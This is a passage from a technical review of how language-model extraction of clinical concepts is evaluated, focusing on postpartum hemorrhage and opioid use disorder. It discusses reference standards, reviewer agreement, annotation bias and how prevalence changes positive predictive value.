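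The exact boundary may matter more. The paper's methods section defines the threshold as more than 500 or 1,000 mL of blood loss, but a figure caption gives it as "at least" those amounts. Woo and colleagues used "or more" in their work on postpartum hemorrhage. Clinicians who estimate by eye tend to write round numbers, so a fair number of women probably have a recorded blood loss of exactly 500 mL.

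The rule flagged 2,598 summaries, which described the 2,270 deliveries. Reviewers checked 300 of the flagged summaries and confirmed 95 percent.

### When the definition changes

To apply ACOG's threshold of 1,000 mL to every birth, a researcher would remove the test for delivery type and change one number. The blood volumes are already in a file, so the new count would take seconds. With direct classification, she would have to put the new definition in the prompt and run the model over all 271,081 summaries again. A classifier trained on examples labeled under the old definition would also need new labels.

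The accuracy figures don't automatically carry over to the new rule. For a stricter threshold, she could reuse most of the existing check, because the reviewers recorded the true blood loss and delivery type in each of the 300 notes. The check is less useful for a looser threshold such as WHO's, which counts a cesarean with a loss of 800 mL as a hemorrhage. The old rule flagged such cesareans only by mistake, so the reviewers' sample contains almost none of them.

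Editing the rule is also not enough when the new definition needs a fact that nobody extracted. ACOG's definition in *Practice Bulletin No. 183* also counts signs of hypovolemia, which aren't among the 24 concepts. Adding them would take a new prompt, another pass over the notes and new annotations to test the answers. WHO's alternative criterion requires a pulse and blood pressure from the first 24 hours, which a summary written days later may leave out. Even a correctly extracted low blood pressure could mislead after a cesarean because anesthesia can cause it, as the WHO guideline group noted.

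The stored concepts can also support a definition based on treatment. Woo and colleagues defined clinically significant hemorrhage by whether a woman received a red blood cell transfusion, a hysterectomy, a balloon in the uterus, or three or more drugs against bleeding. They used structured data, but the list of 24 concepts covers everything in their definition except some of the drugs. Of the 1,786 women in their study who met either this definition or the one based on blood loss, only 309 met both, while 1,156 met only the blood-loss definition and 321 only the treatment definition. If a classifier outputs only whether a patient had a hemorrhage, a researcher can't tell which of these groups she belongs to.

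### Working out the cause

Alsentzer and colleagues used the same concepts to sort hemorrhages into the four causes: tone, tissue, trauma and thrombin. They listed concepts for each cause, and any one of them is enough to assign a hemorrhage to that cause.

To test the rules, clinicians reviewed the 285 summaries in which they had confirmed a hemorrhage. In 27 percent of them, they could not determine the cause from the summary. The team excluded these, partly because a billing code based on information elsewhere in the chart might have been correct but counted as an error. The table compares the language model's concepts with ICD codes on the remaining 208 summaries. O'Leary sutures, which appear under trauma, are stitches placed in the uterus to stop bleeding.

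| Cause | Concepts that assign it | Notes with this cause | Model: sensitivity, PPV | ICD codes: sensitivity, PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | Uterine atony; methylergonovine; carboprost; misoprostol used against bleeding | 87 | 0.931, 0.964 | 0.644, 0.667 |
| Tissue | Placenta accreta spectrum; retained tissue; dilation and curettage; manual extraction of the placenta | 81 | 0.827, 0.957 | 0.370, 0.909 |
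| Trauma | Uterine rupture; surgical injury; O'Leary sutures; a laceration, if no other cause applies | 85 | 0.671, 0.826 | 0.576, 0.690 |
| Thrombin | Coagulation disorder; transfusion of platelets or cryoprecipitate; a high ratio of plasma to red cells | 13 | 0.385, 0.714 | 0.462, 0.600 |

The model did much better than the codes on tone and tissue. It found about 81 of the 87 atonic hemorrhages with three false positives, while the codes found 56 with 28 false positives. For tissue, the codes were usually right when present but found only 30 of 81 cases.

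For thrombin, the codes had a sensitivity of 0.462 and the model 0.385, but the sample had only 13 women in this group. The codes found six of them and the model found five, a difference of one patient. A test comparing the two methods gave a p-value of 1.0, so there is no evidence that they differ. The model's true sensitivity could lie anywhere from about 14 to 68 percent. These results don't show that either method can find these women reliably, and 13 cases are too few to settle which is better.

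Another problem with the thrombin rule is that it counts plasma only when the ratio of plasma to red blood cells is high, and the software can't compute that ratio from the model's yes/no answers about the two.

Flan-T5 found uterine atony mentioned in 11.5 percent of the 2,270 deliveries, but the rule assigned tone to 29.9 percent because it also inferred atony from the drugs used to treat it. This inference is sensible, and the reviewers agreed with nearly all of the tone labels. The same rule would overcount atony in a hospital where doctors routinely gave the drugs as a precaution.

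Trauma had the lowest sensitivity of the three common causes, probably in part because of the exception for lacerations. Small tears are very common in childbirth and most don't cause a hemorrhage, so the rule ignores a laceration if any other cause applies. But causes often occur together, and the 208 notes had 266 causes in total. If a woman bled from both a deep tear and a slack uterus, the rule records only tone. It also records only tone if the model wrongly reports an atony drug in a woman whose only problem was the tear.

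### Asking the model for the diagnosis

Postpartum hemorrhage suits a hand-written rule because it is defined by a number. Opioid use disorder, the compulsive or harmful use of opioid drugs, is not, and the evidence for it is scattered across many notes. Lyu, Paredes Pardo and colleagues (2026) compared both approaches on patients of the University of Florida's hospitals in *A Rubric-Guided Large Language Model Solution for Opioid Use Disorder Computable Phenotyping*. All the patients had some opioid-related entry in their records, such as a prescription or an overdose diagnosis. Two physicians classified 253 of them, 68 with the disorder and 185 without, after setting aside 47 whose charts were inconclusive.

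For direct classification, the team asked gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to read a patient's notes and return a label, a reason and supporting text. The prompt had no examples or list of criteria. Sensitivity was 0.775, specificity 0.602 and PPV 0.415. The model found about 53 of the 68 patients with the disorder and wrongly flagged about 74 of the 185 without it. Its F1 score was 0.536, slightly below the 0.545 from checking whether each patient had a diagnosis code for the disorder.

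For their second method, Lyu and colleagues adapted rules that physicians had written for judging such records and split them into 18 items. The model marked each item as met or not met and gave a quotation for each one it marked as met. The items include a urine test positive for fentanyl, documented heroin use, and confirmed opioid-seeking behavior. Several come in pairs that separate confirmed from suspected evidence, such as "confirmed opioid misuse or abuse" and "suspected opioid misuse or abuse".

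A logistic regression then combined the 18 answers into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₁₈x₁₈))

Each x is 1 if the item is met and 0 if not. Each b is a weight, and meeting an item with a larger weight raises the probability p more. If p exceeds a cut-off, the software labels the patient as a case.

| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis code | 0.662 | 0.719 | 0.466 | 0.545 |
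| Machine learning on 1,745 features | 0.770 | 0.823 | 0.626 | 0.686 |
| Direct classification, zero-shot | 0.775 | 0.602 | 0.415 | 0.536 |
| 18 items and logistic regression | 0.832 | 0.861 | 0.700 | 0.755 |
| The same, with an optimized prompt | 0.858 | 0.867 | 0.715 | 0.774 |

The 18-item method cut false positives from about 74 to 26 and found a few more true cases. Prompt optimization, in which a language model proposes new wordings and the software keeps the one that scores best, gave roughly one more true case and one fewer false positive. With 68 cases, that difference is too small to mean much, although AUROC rose more noticeably, from 0.891 to 0.934.

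The two better methods are not zero-shot. The regression learns its weights from patients whose diagnosis is already known. Lyu and colleagues also used labeled patients to choose the cut-off that maximized sensitivity plus specificity, and the prompt optimization software used the labels to score each of the 12 candidate prompts. To avoid testing on the training patients, the team repeatedly trained on four fifths of the patients and scored the remaining fifth. Each round used about 202 labeled patients for training, including about 54 cases, or about three cases for each of the 18 weights. Another hospital could reuse the weights without labels, but it would need its own labels to check whether they still worked.

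The 18-item method differs from the direct prompt by including physicians' criteria, asking for each piece of evidence separately, and learning how much each piece should count. It is hard to say which of these differences produced the improvement. The results don't include a direct prompt with the physicians' criteria or the 18 items with weights set by hand, either of which would have shown how well a hospital could do without labels. The cut-off may have mattered too. Direct classification had an AUROC of 0.805, but yes/no answers with the same sensitivity and specificity would give only 0.69, so the model must have produced some kind of graded score. A stricter cut-off would have given fewer false positives and more missed cases.

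*Computable Structured Phenotype Versus Large Language Model Identification of Opioid Use Disorder* (Molina, Fenton et al., 2026) found nearly the opposite. Among emergency department patients, few of whom had the disorder, a language model had near-perfect specificity and a higher PPV than a rule based on structured data, though the rule was slightly more sensitive. Differences between the two patient groups probably explain much of the disagreement. Most emergency department patients have nothing in their notes to suggest opioid problems, so they are easy to rule out. Every patient in the Florida study had an opioid-related record, so a model that labels every suspected case as confirmed will often be wrong.

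### Written rules and the model's own judgment

When a written definition exists, a rule program may apply it more accurately than a language model. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on lung cancer guidelines, in which a patient's stage, genetic markers and earlier treatment determine one of nine treatment scenarios. Both received the same facts about each patient. The program chose the same scenario as the clinician's treatment plan in 79.9 percent of cases. The model did so in 38.3 percent of cases when it had only the list of scenarios, and in 59.5 percent when the prompt included the guideline's rules word for word. Telling the model to reason step by step didn't help (58.3 percent), and adding nine worked examples lowered agreement to 35.4 percent.

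Almost all of the gap came from patients whose cancer had spread. For them, the program scored 86.8 percent and the best prompt scored 52.1 percent. For the others, the program scored 73.5 percent and the model scored up to 69.4 percent. Lu and colleagues tested only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and a much larger one may follow written rules far better. Still, checking a hemorrhage threshold only requires comparing two numbers, which ordinary code does reliably.

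A rule's accuracy depends on the facts it receives. When a model supplied the facts in fixed fields, including the evidence for the cancer's stage, Lu and colleagues' program agreed with the clinicians in 67.0 percent of cases. When the same program worked from a free-text description of the patient and the stage the model predicted, agreement fell to 24.7 percent. Alsentzer and colleagues also tested a regular expression for blood loss, which found 53.5 percent of the recorded values with a PPV of 0.737, compared with 74.5 percent and 0.905 for Flan-T5. Applying the hemorrhage rule to the regular expression's values would have missed more women and wrongly flagged more.

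Extracting a fixed list of facts also discards whatever is not on the list. Woo and colleagues measured this loss on a related task, predicting hemorrhage before labor begins. On later deliveries, a model fine-tuned to predict directly from prenatal notes had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.80. A separate classifier that used structured data and a fixed set of risk factors extracted by a model had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.78. The direct model learned from more than 15,000 past deliveries with known outcomes, and there is no written definition of impending hemorrhage that a rule could apply. The extra information in the text is less useful when there is a definition, as there is for hemorrhages that have already happened.

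### What the intermediate facts let a reader check

Alsentzer and colleagues call their method interpretable because a reader can evaluate each concept that contributed to the diagnosis. This is largely true for the hemorrhage rule. Each flagged note comes with a delivery type and one or more blood volumes, which a reader can check against the text in a minute or two. If the sum is wrong, as in note A, the reader can see why.

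The stored concepts also let researchers spot errors across thousands of notes. Flan-T5 flagged uterine rupture in 106 of the 2,270 deliveries with hemorrhage (4.7 percent). An obstetrician would find that rate suspiciously high, and at the model's PPV for rupture on the test notes, only about 38 of the 106 would be real. Each false positive puts a delivery in the trauma group. A researcher can fix and rerun the prompt for rupture without changing the others. With direct classification, the researcher would see only that the number of trauma cases seemed high.

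Lyu and colleagues' system provides more evidence for each decision, since every item marked as met has a quotation. They attribute the link between evidence and diagnosis to the model's attention mechanism, which determines how strongly each token influences the others, but the quotation and the item it supports are more useful to a reader. Their direct classifier also returned a reason and supporting text, though the stated reason may not be what determined its answer. With the 18 items, the formula computes the answer only from the marked items.

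Prompt optimization weakened this advantage somewhat. The item "confirmed opioid misuse" originally required a documented history of misuse or abuse. The optimized wording added opioid dependence, diagnosis codes for opioid disorders, use of heroin or fentanyl, and treatment with the drug buprenorphine. Heroin use and drug treatment for the disorder already had their own items, so one sentence in a note can now count two or three times. The software kept this wording because it improved the F1 score, but a physician who reads "confirmed opioid misuse: met" can no longer tell what the notes contained without reading the quotation. The overlap also makes the weights harder to interpret, since the regression can divide weight between these items in many ways.

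Intermediate facts help much more with false positives than with missed cases. A false positive leaves something to inspect, such as a wrong number or a quotation that doesn't support the item. When the model overlooks the only sentence that records a blood loss, the field is empty, just as it is for a note that never gave one. Flan-T5 missed a quarter of the blood-loss values in the test notes, and a reader could find them only by going back to the notes.

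## What the model's answers are checked against

Sensitivity and PPV depend on the reference standard, the answer that researchers treat as correct. For postpartum hemorrhage, that could be what is written in the discharge summary, a reviewer's conclusion after reading the whole chart, or the amount of blood the woman actually lost. These can differ for the same delivery.

In a hypothetical case, a woman loses 800 mL of blood in a vaginal birth at a hospital with a 500 mL threshold for postpartum hemorrhage. The midwife estimates the loss by eye and records 450 mL, and the doctor copies that figure into the discharge summary. Elsewhere in the chart, laboratory results show a sharp fall in her hemoglobin (the protein that carries oxygen in the blood), and the drug record lists carboprost. The model extracts 450 mL, so the rule does not flag her.

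| Reference | Evidence | Correct answer under this reference | How the model's result counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | "EBL 450 cc" | No hemorrhage | True negative |
| Whole chart | Fall in hemoglobin, carboprost | Hemorrhage | False negative |
| Actual blood loss | 800 mL | Hemorrhage | False negative |

Alsentzer and colleagues checked Flan-T5's answers against the discharge summary, both for the 24 concepts and for the diagnosis of hemorrhage. This comparison is a fair test of whether Flan-T5 can read a note, but it can't detect a hemorrhage that the note omits or understates.

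In *Hospital discharge data is not accurate enough to monitor the incidence* (Walther, Halfon and colleagues, 2021), a trained physician at a Swiss university hospital read the full electronic records of 334 deliveries, including anesthesia notes and prescriptions. The physician looked for a recorded blood loss above the threshold, a fall in hemoglobin of more than 2 g/dL, a doctor's diagnosis of hemorrhage, or drug treatment for it. Colleagues discussed unclear cases until they reached a consensus.

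Reading a whole chart takes more judgment than finding a statement in a note. In *Evaluation of Natural Language Processing for the Identification of Crohn Disease–Related Variables*, annotators recorded only what the text stated and could not answer "yes" by inference. Sivaraman, Turnham and colleagues (2026), in *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?*, helped seven cancer research teams set up 14 extraction tasks on real patient records, and only two of the tasks worked without significant revision. The researchers had to decide which notes to trust, how to handle uncertain statements, when events had happened and how to combine sources, and they found these judgments hard to put into a prompt. A model that reads single notes well may therefore do much worse when checked against a whole-chart review.

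### Annotation and agreement between reviewers

In annotation, people read notes and label them. In the hemorrhage study, one of four annotators experienced with obstetric notes highlighted each relevant phrase and assigned it to a concept. A clinician then reviewed all the annotations. This catches mistakes, but the clinician saw the first person's labels, so the study can't measure how often two people would agree independently. The Crohn disease team had two annotators separately label 15 of every 100 records. It treated low agreement as a sign that the written guidelines were inadequate or that the facts were hard to identify in the text.

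The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two reviewers would reach by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of charts on which they agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each kept their own totals of yes and no answers but assigned them to charts at random.

The opioid study provides an example. Both physicians gave a definite yes or no for 30 patients, and they agreed on 28. Lyu and colleagues report a kappa of 0.865, which fits a split in which one physician found the disorder in 12 patients and the other in 14. The calculation is then:

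1. Observed agreement is 28/30 = 0.9333.
2. By chance, both would say yes for 12/30 × 14/30 = 0.1867 of the patients and no for 18/30 × 16/30 = 0.3200, which makes 0.5067 in total.
3. Kappa is (0.9333 − 0.5067) / (1 − 0.5067) = 0.865.

Correcting for chance agreement matters more when cases are rare. Suppose two reviewers each find a hemorrhage in 5 of 100 charts, but they have only 2 of those charts in common. They agree on 94 of the 100 charts, but they would agree on about 90 by chance, so kappa is only 0.37.

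Kappa measures only how consistent reviewers are with each other, so it can be high even when they are wrong. Two reviewers who read "EBL 450 cc" in the invented woman's summary will both conclude that she had no hemorrhage, even if she did.

### How highlighted phrases can bias annotators

Alsentzer and colleagues collected their annotations with PRAnCER, a program for labeling clinical text. Regular expressions first highlighted candidate phrases, and the annotator confirmed or rejected each one. The team found that highlighting sped up the work and helped annotators find more mentions, but warned that annotators might rely on the highlights too much.

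An experiment on the same platform provides evidence for that worry. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (Levy, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021), 18 clinicians and senior medical students labeled clinical concepts in hospital notes, some with suggestions already marked in the text and some without. Those with suggestions found slightly more concepts overall. But they labeled a median of only 58 percent of the phrases that the software had not marked, compared with 74 percent for people working from a clean note. Only three people worked without suggestions in this part of the study, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Participants also kept a third of the suggestions that covered the wrong words. In an exit survey, everyone who had worked with suggestions believed the suggestions had made the remaining phrases easier to find.

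Because of this bias, the published scores may somewhat favor the regular expressions over Flan-T5. Suppose a note contains "oozing from all sites", the pattern for coagulation disorders doesn't match it, and the annotator, looking mainly at highlighted phrases, overlooks it. The reference then records no coagulation disorder. The regular expression's miss counts as a true negative, and if Flan-T5 finds the phrase, its correct answer counts as a false positive. If Flan-T5 also misses the phrase, both methods look more sensitive than they are.

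Suggestions don't always have this effect. In *Digital Registrar*, Chow, Chang and colleagues (2026) had two pathologists label 893 cancer reports starting from a language model's draft. The pathologists also labeled 196 of these reports without the draft, and kappa differed by only 0.015 on average with and without it. They had a fixed list of fields to fill in, so a missing answer was easy to see. Levy's participants had to notice the phrases themselves, which is closer to what the hemorrhage annotators did. As a precaution, Levy and colleagues suggest showing the highlights only after someone has annotated the clean note.

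### The same codes against different references

A method's score can change a great deal when the reference changes, even if the method's answers stay the same. *Accuracy of international classification of diseases, ninth revision, codes for postpartum hemorrhage* (Butwick, Walsh and colleagues, 2018) compared billing codes with recorded blood loss for 35,614 cesarean deliveries at Kaiser Permanente hospitals in Northern California. It scored the codes twice, against blood-loss thresholds of 1,000 mL and 1,500 mL. The table converts the paper's percentages into approximate numbers of women per 1,000 cesareans.

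| | Loss of at least 1,000 mL | Loss of at least 1,500 mL |
|---|---|---|
| Women above the threshold | 240 | 50 |
| Women with a hemorrhage code | 90 | 90 |
| Women with a code and above the threshold | 67 | 31 |
| Sensitivity | 27.8% | 61.7% |
| PPV | 74.5% | 34.2% |

About 190 of every 1,000 women lost between 1,000 and 1,500 mL, and only about 36 of them had a code. At the higher threshold, these women no longer count as cases. Sensitivity rises because most of them were missed cases at the lower threshold, while PPV falls because the 36 with a code become false positives. The 61.7 percent and the 74.5 percent come from different thresholds, so together they don't describe how the codes perform at either one.

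In Sweden, the codes performed far better. *Accuracy of postpartum hemorrhage coding in the Swedish Pregnancy Register* (Ladfors, Muraca and colleagues, 2021) studied 609,807 deliveries and counted a blood loss above 1,000 mL as a hemorrhage. Sensitivity was 88.5 percent and PPV was 92.0 percent. Swedish hospitals used a later revision of the ICD, and their staff may code more thoroughly or may have had the same 1,000 mL threshold in mind when assigning codes. The codes and blood volumes came from the same register, so a wrong volume could lead to a wrong code that still counted as correct.

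Walther and colleagues checked the codes against their chart review and found a sensitivity of only 38.2 percent and a specificity of 99.4 percent. They also wrote a program that searched letters and operative reports for blood loss. It found 95.2 percent of the hemorrhages that the reviewer identified, though some of that agreement was expected because the reviewer had read the same blood volumes. Between 2014 and 2016, the share of births with a hemorrhage code rose from 6.0 to 7.9 percent, while the share the program identified fell from 13.8 to 10.8 percent.

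Studies sometimes score a language model against codes, as the PrecLLM study of metastasis did. If a model flagged every hemorrhage at the Swiss hospital and nothing else, only 38.2 percent of its flags would match a code, so its PPV would appear to be 0.38 when it was actually 1.

### Blood loss or treatment

The choice between a blood-loss definition and a treatment definition of hemorrhage has an even larger effect. In the study by Woo and colleagues, only 309 of the 1,786 women who met at least one definition met both. The two definitions agree on 92.6 percent of deliveries, mostly because another 18,206 women met neither, but kappa is 0.26.

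Suppose that a model applies the blood-loss definition perfectly, and a researcher scores it against the treatment definition. It would find 309 of the 630 women who met the treatment definition, a sensitivity of 0.49, and 309 of its 1,465 flags would be correct, a PPV of 0.21. Nobody would use a model with those scores, yet it would have made no errors in reading the notes. (The paper's text gives 748 women who met the treatment definition, but the counts in its table add up to 630.)

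Both groups of women who met only one definition probably include real hemorrhages. A woman who loses 600 mL in a vaginal birth and recovers after one drug meets only the blood-loss definition. Of the 321 women who met only the treatment definition, 218 received red blood cells. Some may have lost more blood than anyone recorded, while others may have been anemic before the birth and needed a transfusion after an ordinary loss. Researchers studying the effects of blood loss would reasonably use a different reference from those studying the demand for transfusions.

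### Errors in judging blood loss by eye

Staff tend to underestimate blood loss by eye, which also affects the reference standard. The review by Hancock and colleagues includes a study of 150 vaginal births in which visual estimates were 30 percent lower than measurements made by weighing the blood, regardless of the staff's profession or experience.

If estimates run 30 percent low, a woman must lose about 715 mL before the recorded figure reaches the 500 mL threshold, and about 1,430 mL before it reaches the 1,000 mL threshold. Six of the eight studies that compared estimates with a laboratory method found that underestimation grew with the volume lost, and small losses tended to be overestimated. No single correction factor would therefore fix the recorded figures. Training helped in the short term, but one team found that its participants' accuracy had declined when it retested them after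 nine months.

A reviewer can catch only some of these errors by checking the rest of the chart. In one study in the review, 8.9 percent of women had a hemorrhage by visual estimate, while 16.2 percent did by the fall in hematocrit, the share of blood volume that red cells take up. But hemoglobin and hematocrit don't fall immediately in acute bleeding, and transfusions and intravenous fluids change them. The Swiss records contained a before-and-after hemoglobin comparison for only a fifth of the women. Weighing the blood or collecting it in a calibrated drape gives a better reference, but only for births where staff did so.

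### Charts that reviewers cannot decide

Reviewers sometimes can't tell whether a patient had the condition. In the opioid study, the team left 47 of 300 patients out of the scoring because the physicians had labeled them "unknown".

The physicians both reviewed 40 of the patients. They agreed on 93.3 percent of the patients to whom both gave a definite label, but on 77.5 percent, or 31 of 40, when "unknown" counted as an answer. These figures imply that they agreed on a definite label for 28 patients and on "unknown" for three. They gave opposite labels to two, and for the remaining seven, one physician gave a definite label and the other answered "unknown." Most of their disagreements therefore involved uncertainty, and the scores leave out many of these patients.

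In use, the software would also have to label the 47 undecidable patients. The best method in the study flagged about 83 of the 253 patients, and about 58 of the flags were correct, a PPV of 0.70. If it also flagged 20 of the undecidable patients, PPV would fall to 0.56 if none of them had the disorder and rise to 0.76 if all of them did. The true figure depends on diagnoses that nobody could make from the chart. Researchers could at least report how many undecidable patients the model flags, so that readers can work out this range.

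The number of charts that reviewers can't decide depends on the question and on how much of the record they can read. Walther and colleagues excluded only two of 334 deliveries, because their physician had the full record and the condition was defined partly by a number. Alsentzer's reviewers had only the discharge summary and couldn't determine the cause of 27 percent of hemorrhages. The published accuracy for causes leaves those cases out, although the software still applied its rules to such notes.

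Researchers can also keep more of the difficult cases. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), two annotators answered questions about patients with a blood cancer. If only one annotator abstained, a senior specialist decided the answer. The team dropped a question only when both abstained.

### Reference labels from a language model

Because physicians' time is expensive, some researchers have a language model produce the reference labels. Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) did this in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, which studied whether a model trained on patients' notes would reveal their diagnoses. OpenAI's GPT-5 read each patient's notes and labeled whether the patient had each of six sensitive diagnoses, including depression, HIV infection and abortion.

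GPT-5 also judged whether the notes written by the trained model disclosed a diagnosis. To check its judgments, a person labeled 300 of the notes without seeing GPT-5's answers. The two agreed on 85 percent of them, with a kappa of 0.72, a level many researchers would accept. But 19 of GPT-5's 51 positive labels were wrong, while it missed no positive notes. In 15 of those 19 errors, its only evidence was symptoms, such as those that might suggest depression in someone who had not been diagnosed with it.

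The team then reviewed every positive label that rested on symptoms alone. The reviewer changed 118 of 186 to negative among the reference labels and 890 of 1,084 among the labels for generated notes. Much of this happened because the prompt for the generated notes told GPT-5 to count symptoms attributed to the patient as positive. The model largely followed its instructions, but their definition was looser than the researchers wanted.

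The review also found 29 patients labeled negative even though GPT-5 had quoted evidence of the diagnosis. Failed calls to the model had created duplicate records, and the reviewer changed 24 of these labels to positive. The design called for 1,200 patients with a diagnosis across the six groups, so the 118 reversals affected about a tenth of them. The team reviewed only these two sets of labels, so any errors in the others remain.

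Model-generated labels are a riskier reference when the model being tested resembles the one that produced them. If both models misread "rupture" as uterine rupture, the error counts as a correct answer. Before relying on such labels, researchers need to compare a sample of them with independent human labels, and they should report agreement separately for positive and negative labels. Overall agreement for GPT-5's labels was 85 percent, even though 37 percent of its positive labels were wrong.

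### Rechecking the disagreements

When a model and a reviewer disagree, the reviewer may be wrong. In *Enhancing Detection of Message Intents in a Mobile Health Smoking-Cessation Intervention*, a model disagreed with trained students' labels on 15 percent of the text messages in the test set. An expert who reviewed these disagreements sided with the students in 55 percent, with the model in 39 percent, and with neither in 6 percent. In *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health*, where the task was to rate the quality of published studies, an expert sided with the human in 40 of 85 disagreements, with the model in 26, and with neither in 19.

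In *Documenting Trofinetide Treatment Phenotypes in Rett Syndrome with a Dual-LLM Consensus Pipeline*, the reviewers and the pipeline disagreed on 29 of 183 labels for diarrhea as a side effect. Nearly half of these disagreements were about what should count as a case. The pipeline's accuracy was 84.2 percent, and would be 91.8 percent if its labels in the disagreements over definition counted as correct. The reviewers had worked without a written guideline, which makes such disagreements more likely and harder to settle afterwards.

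Correcting the reference in this way is sensible, but it favors the model if the expert looks only at disagreements. The model's score rises each time the expert sides with it and can never fall, because nobody checks for cases where the model and the reviewer made the same mistake.

Suppose the smoking-cessation test set had 1,000 messages, each with one answer. The model and the students would disagree on 150, and the expert would side with the model on about 58 of them. The model's accuracy would rise from 85 percent to about 91 percent if all 850 answers they agreed on were right. If 3 percent of those were wrong, the true accuracy would be about 88 percent.

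Models and human reviewers sometimes make the same mistakes, since the same notes tend to be hard for both. In *Automated identification of radiotherapy treatment sites from unstructured physician notes*, at least one human reviewer also made an error in four of the eight cases the model got wrong. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of factual errors in medical text, tested for shared mistakes directly by planting errors. The human annotators and a GPT-5 judge all missed the same 35 planted errors, so reviewing their disagreements would not have found them.

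To estimate such errors, an expert can also recheck a random sample of the cases where the model and the reviewer agreed. For hemorrhage, this sample should include notes that both marked negative, because nothing else would prompt a second look at blood loss that both missed. The expert should not know which answer came from the model. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), physicians recomputed the answers under single-blind conditions, but only for 50 cases drawn from a list ranked by disagreement.

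## How prevalence and sampling change the reported metrics

Even with a perfect reference standard, a model's PPV depends on how common the condition is in the notes it is applied to. Flan-T5 had a PPV of 0.914 for detecting direct mentions of postpartum hemorrhage in the test notes. If it made errors at the same rates on ordinary delivery notes, more than half of its flags would be wrong.

### Calculating PPV at another prevalence

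Let p be the prevalence. The model correctly flags a share of all notes equal to sensitivity × p. It wrongly flags a share equal to (1 − specificity) × (1 − p). PPV is the correct flags divided by all flags:

PPV = sensitivity × p / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

In the test set, 362 of 1,175 notes mentioned a hemorrhage, so p was 0.308. Sensitivity was 0.881 and specificity 0.963, which gives

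PPV = (0.881 × 0.308) / (0.881 × 0.308 + 0.037 × 0.692) = 0.914

Alsentzer and colleagues put the worldwide frequency of postpartum hemorrhage at 2 to 3 percent of pregnancies. With p at 0.03, the same sensitivity and specificity give

PPV = (0.881 × 0.03) / (0.881 × 0.03 + 0.037 × 0.97) = 0.42

The table shows the calculation for 10,000 notes.

| Prevalence | Notes with a mention | True positives | False positives | PPV |
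|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30.8% (test set) | 3,081 | 2,714 | 256 | 0.91 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 881 | 333 | 0.73 |
| 3% | 300 | 264 | 359 | 0.42 |
| 1% | 100 | 88 | 366 | 0.19 |

False positives increase only slightly down the table because, in every row, most notes do not mention the condition. True positives fall by a factor of about 30.

The 3 percent is only an example. The formula uses the share of notes that mention a hemorrhage, which can differ from the share of women who had one. The share of women also depends on how hemorrhage is defined. In *Direct Comparison of Three Postpartum Hemorrhage Risk Assessment Tools*, a study of 525 women at one American hospital, 13.3 percent had a hemorrhage at a threshold of 1,000 mL of blood loss and 36.8 percent at 500 mL. If the notes mentioned hemorrhage at those rates, Flan-T5's PPV would be 0.79 at the first rate and 0.93 at the second.

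### Enriched samples and the spectrum effect

Alsentzer and colleagues chose test notes with a hemorrhage code so that more of them would contain the concepts they wanted to test. Enriching the sample this way saves annotators a lot of reading. At a prevalence of 3 percent, they would have had to read about 12,000 random notes to find 362 that mentioned a hemorrhage.

However, the PPV from an enriched sample doesn't apply to ordinary notes. *Calculating Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values for Correlated Eye Data* advises against computing PPV directly from a study that oversamples people with the disease, and recommends using the formula above with the real prevalence. An enriched sample can still give the right PPV if the model will only read records selected in the same way. Larghero, Schneeweiss and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying interstitial lung disease with large language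 models*, tested 12 models on 309 cancer patients who all had a diagnosis code for the disease, which inflames or scars the lungs. A drug-safety study that selects patients by those codes before applying one of the models could use that model's PPV from this test.

The formula assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same on ordinary notes, and they may not. The 813 test notes without a direct mention still had a hemorrhage code. Many of them probably describe heavy bleeding, transfusions or a curettage, any of which could cause a false positive. A summary of an uneventful birth contains little of this, so specificity may well be higher on ordinary notes. If it were 0.99, PPV at 3 percent prevalence would be 0.73. But ordinary notes could also contain sources of error that are rare in the test set, such as a mention of a hemorrhage after an earlier birth. If these lowered specificity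 to 0.95, PPV would be 0.35. The 0.42 is therefore an illustration of the arithmetic, not a forecast.

Sensitivity could change too, because the test set contains no notes about hemorrhages that nobody coded. The hemorrhages that coders noticed may be the ones that doctors described in plain terms.

Researchers call this the spectrum effect. A test performs differently in groups with different mixes of severe, mild and borderline cases. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain that most conditions lie on a continuum, and a test is most likely to misclassify people near the cut-off. In their invented example, one study of a test for bacterial infection compares 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 patients from an orthopedic clinic, who are easy to distinguish from the infected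 group, and finds a sensitivity and specificity of 97 percent. Another study tests the general population, where 10 percent are infected, and finds a sensitivity of 72 percent and a specificity of 92 percent. In a family practice where 10 percent of patients are infected, the first study's figures imply a PPV of 78 percent and the second's a PPV of 50 percent.

*The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Murad, Lin and colleagues, 2023) measured the pattern in 6,909 studies of diagnostic tests. In the quarter of studies with the highest prevalence, the odds that a test detected a true case were 1.47 times as high as in the quarter with the lowest, and the odds that it correctly cleared a non-case were 0.47 times as high. Applying both ratios in reverse to Flan-T5 would lower its sensitivity to about 0.83 and raise its specificity to about 0.98. PPV at 3 percent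 prevalence would then be 0.59 instead of 0.42. This conversion is rough because the studies evaluated scans, blood tests and physical examinations, and a program that reads notes may behave differently.

Measuring specificity on a random sample of ordinary notes would resolve this, but the sample has to be fairly large. If Flan-T5 made no false positives on 300 ordinary notes that don't mention the condition, its true false positive rate could still be as high as 1.2 percent, which would mean a PPV of 0.69 at 3 percent prevalence. Reviewers can also measure PPV directly by checking a random sample of the notes that the model flags in the whole cohort.

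### Accuracy and F1

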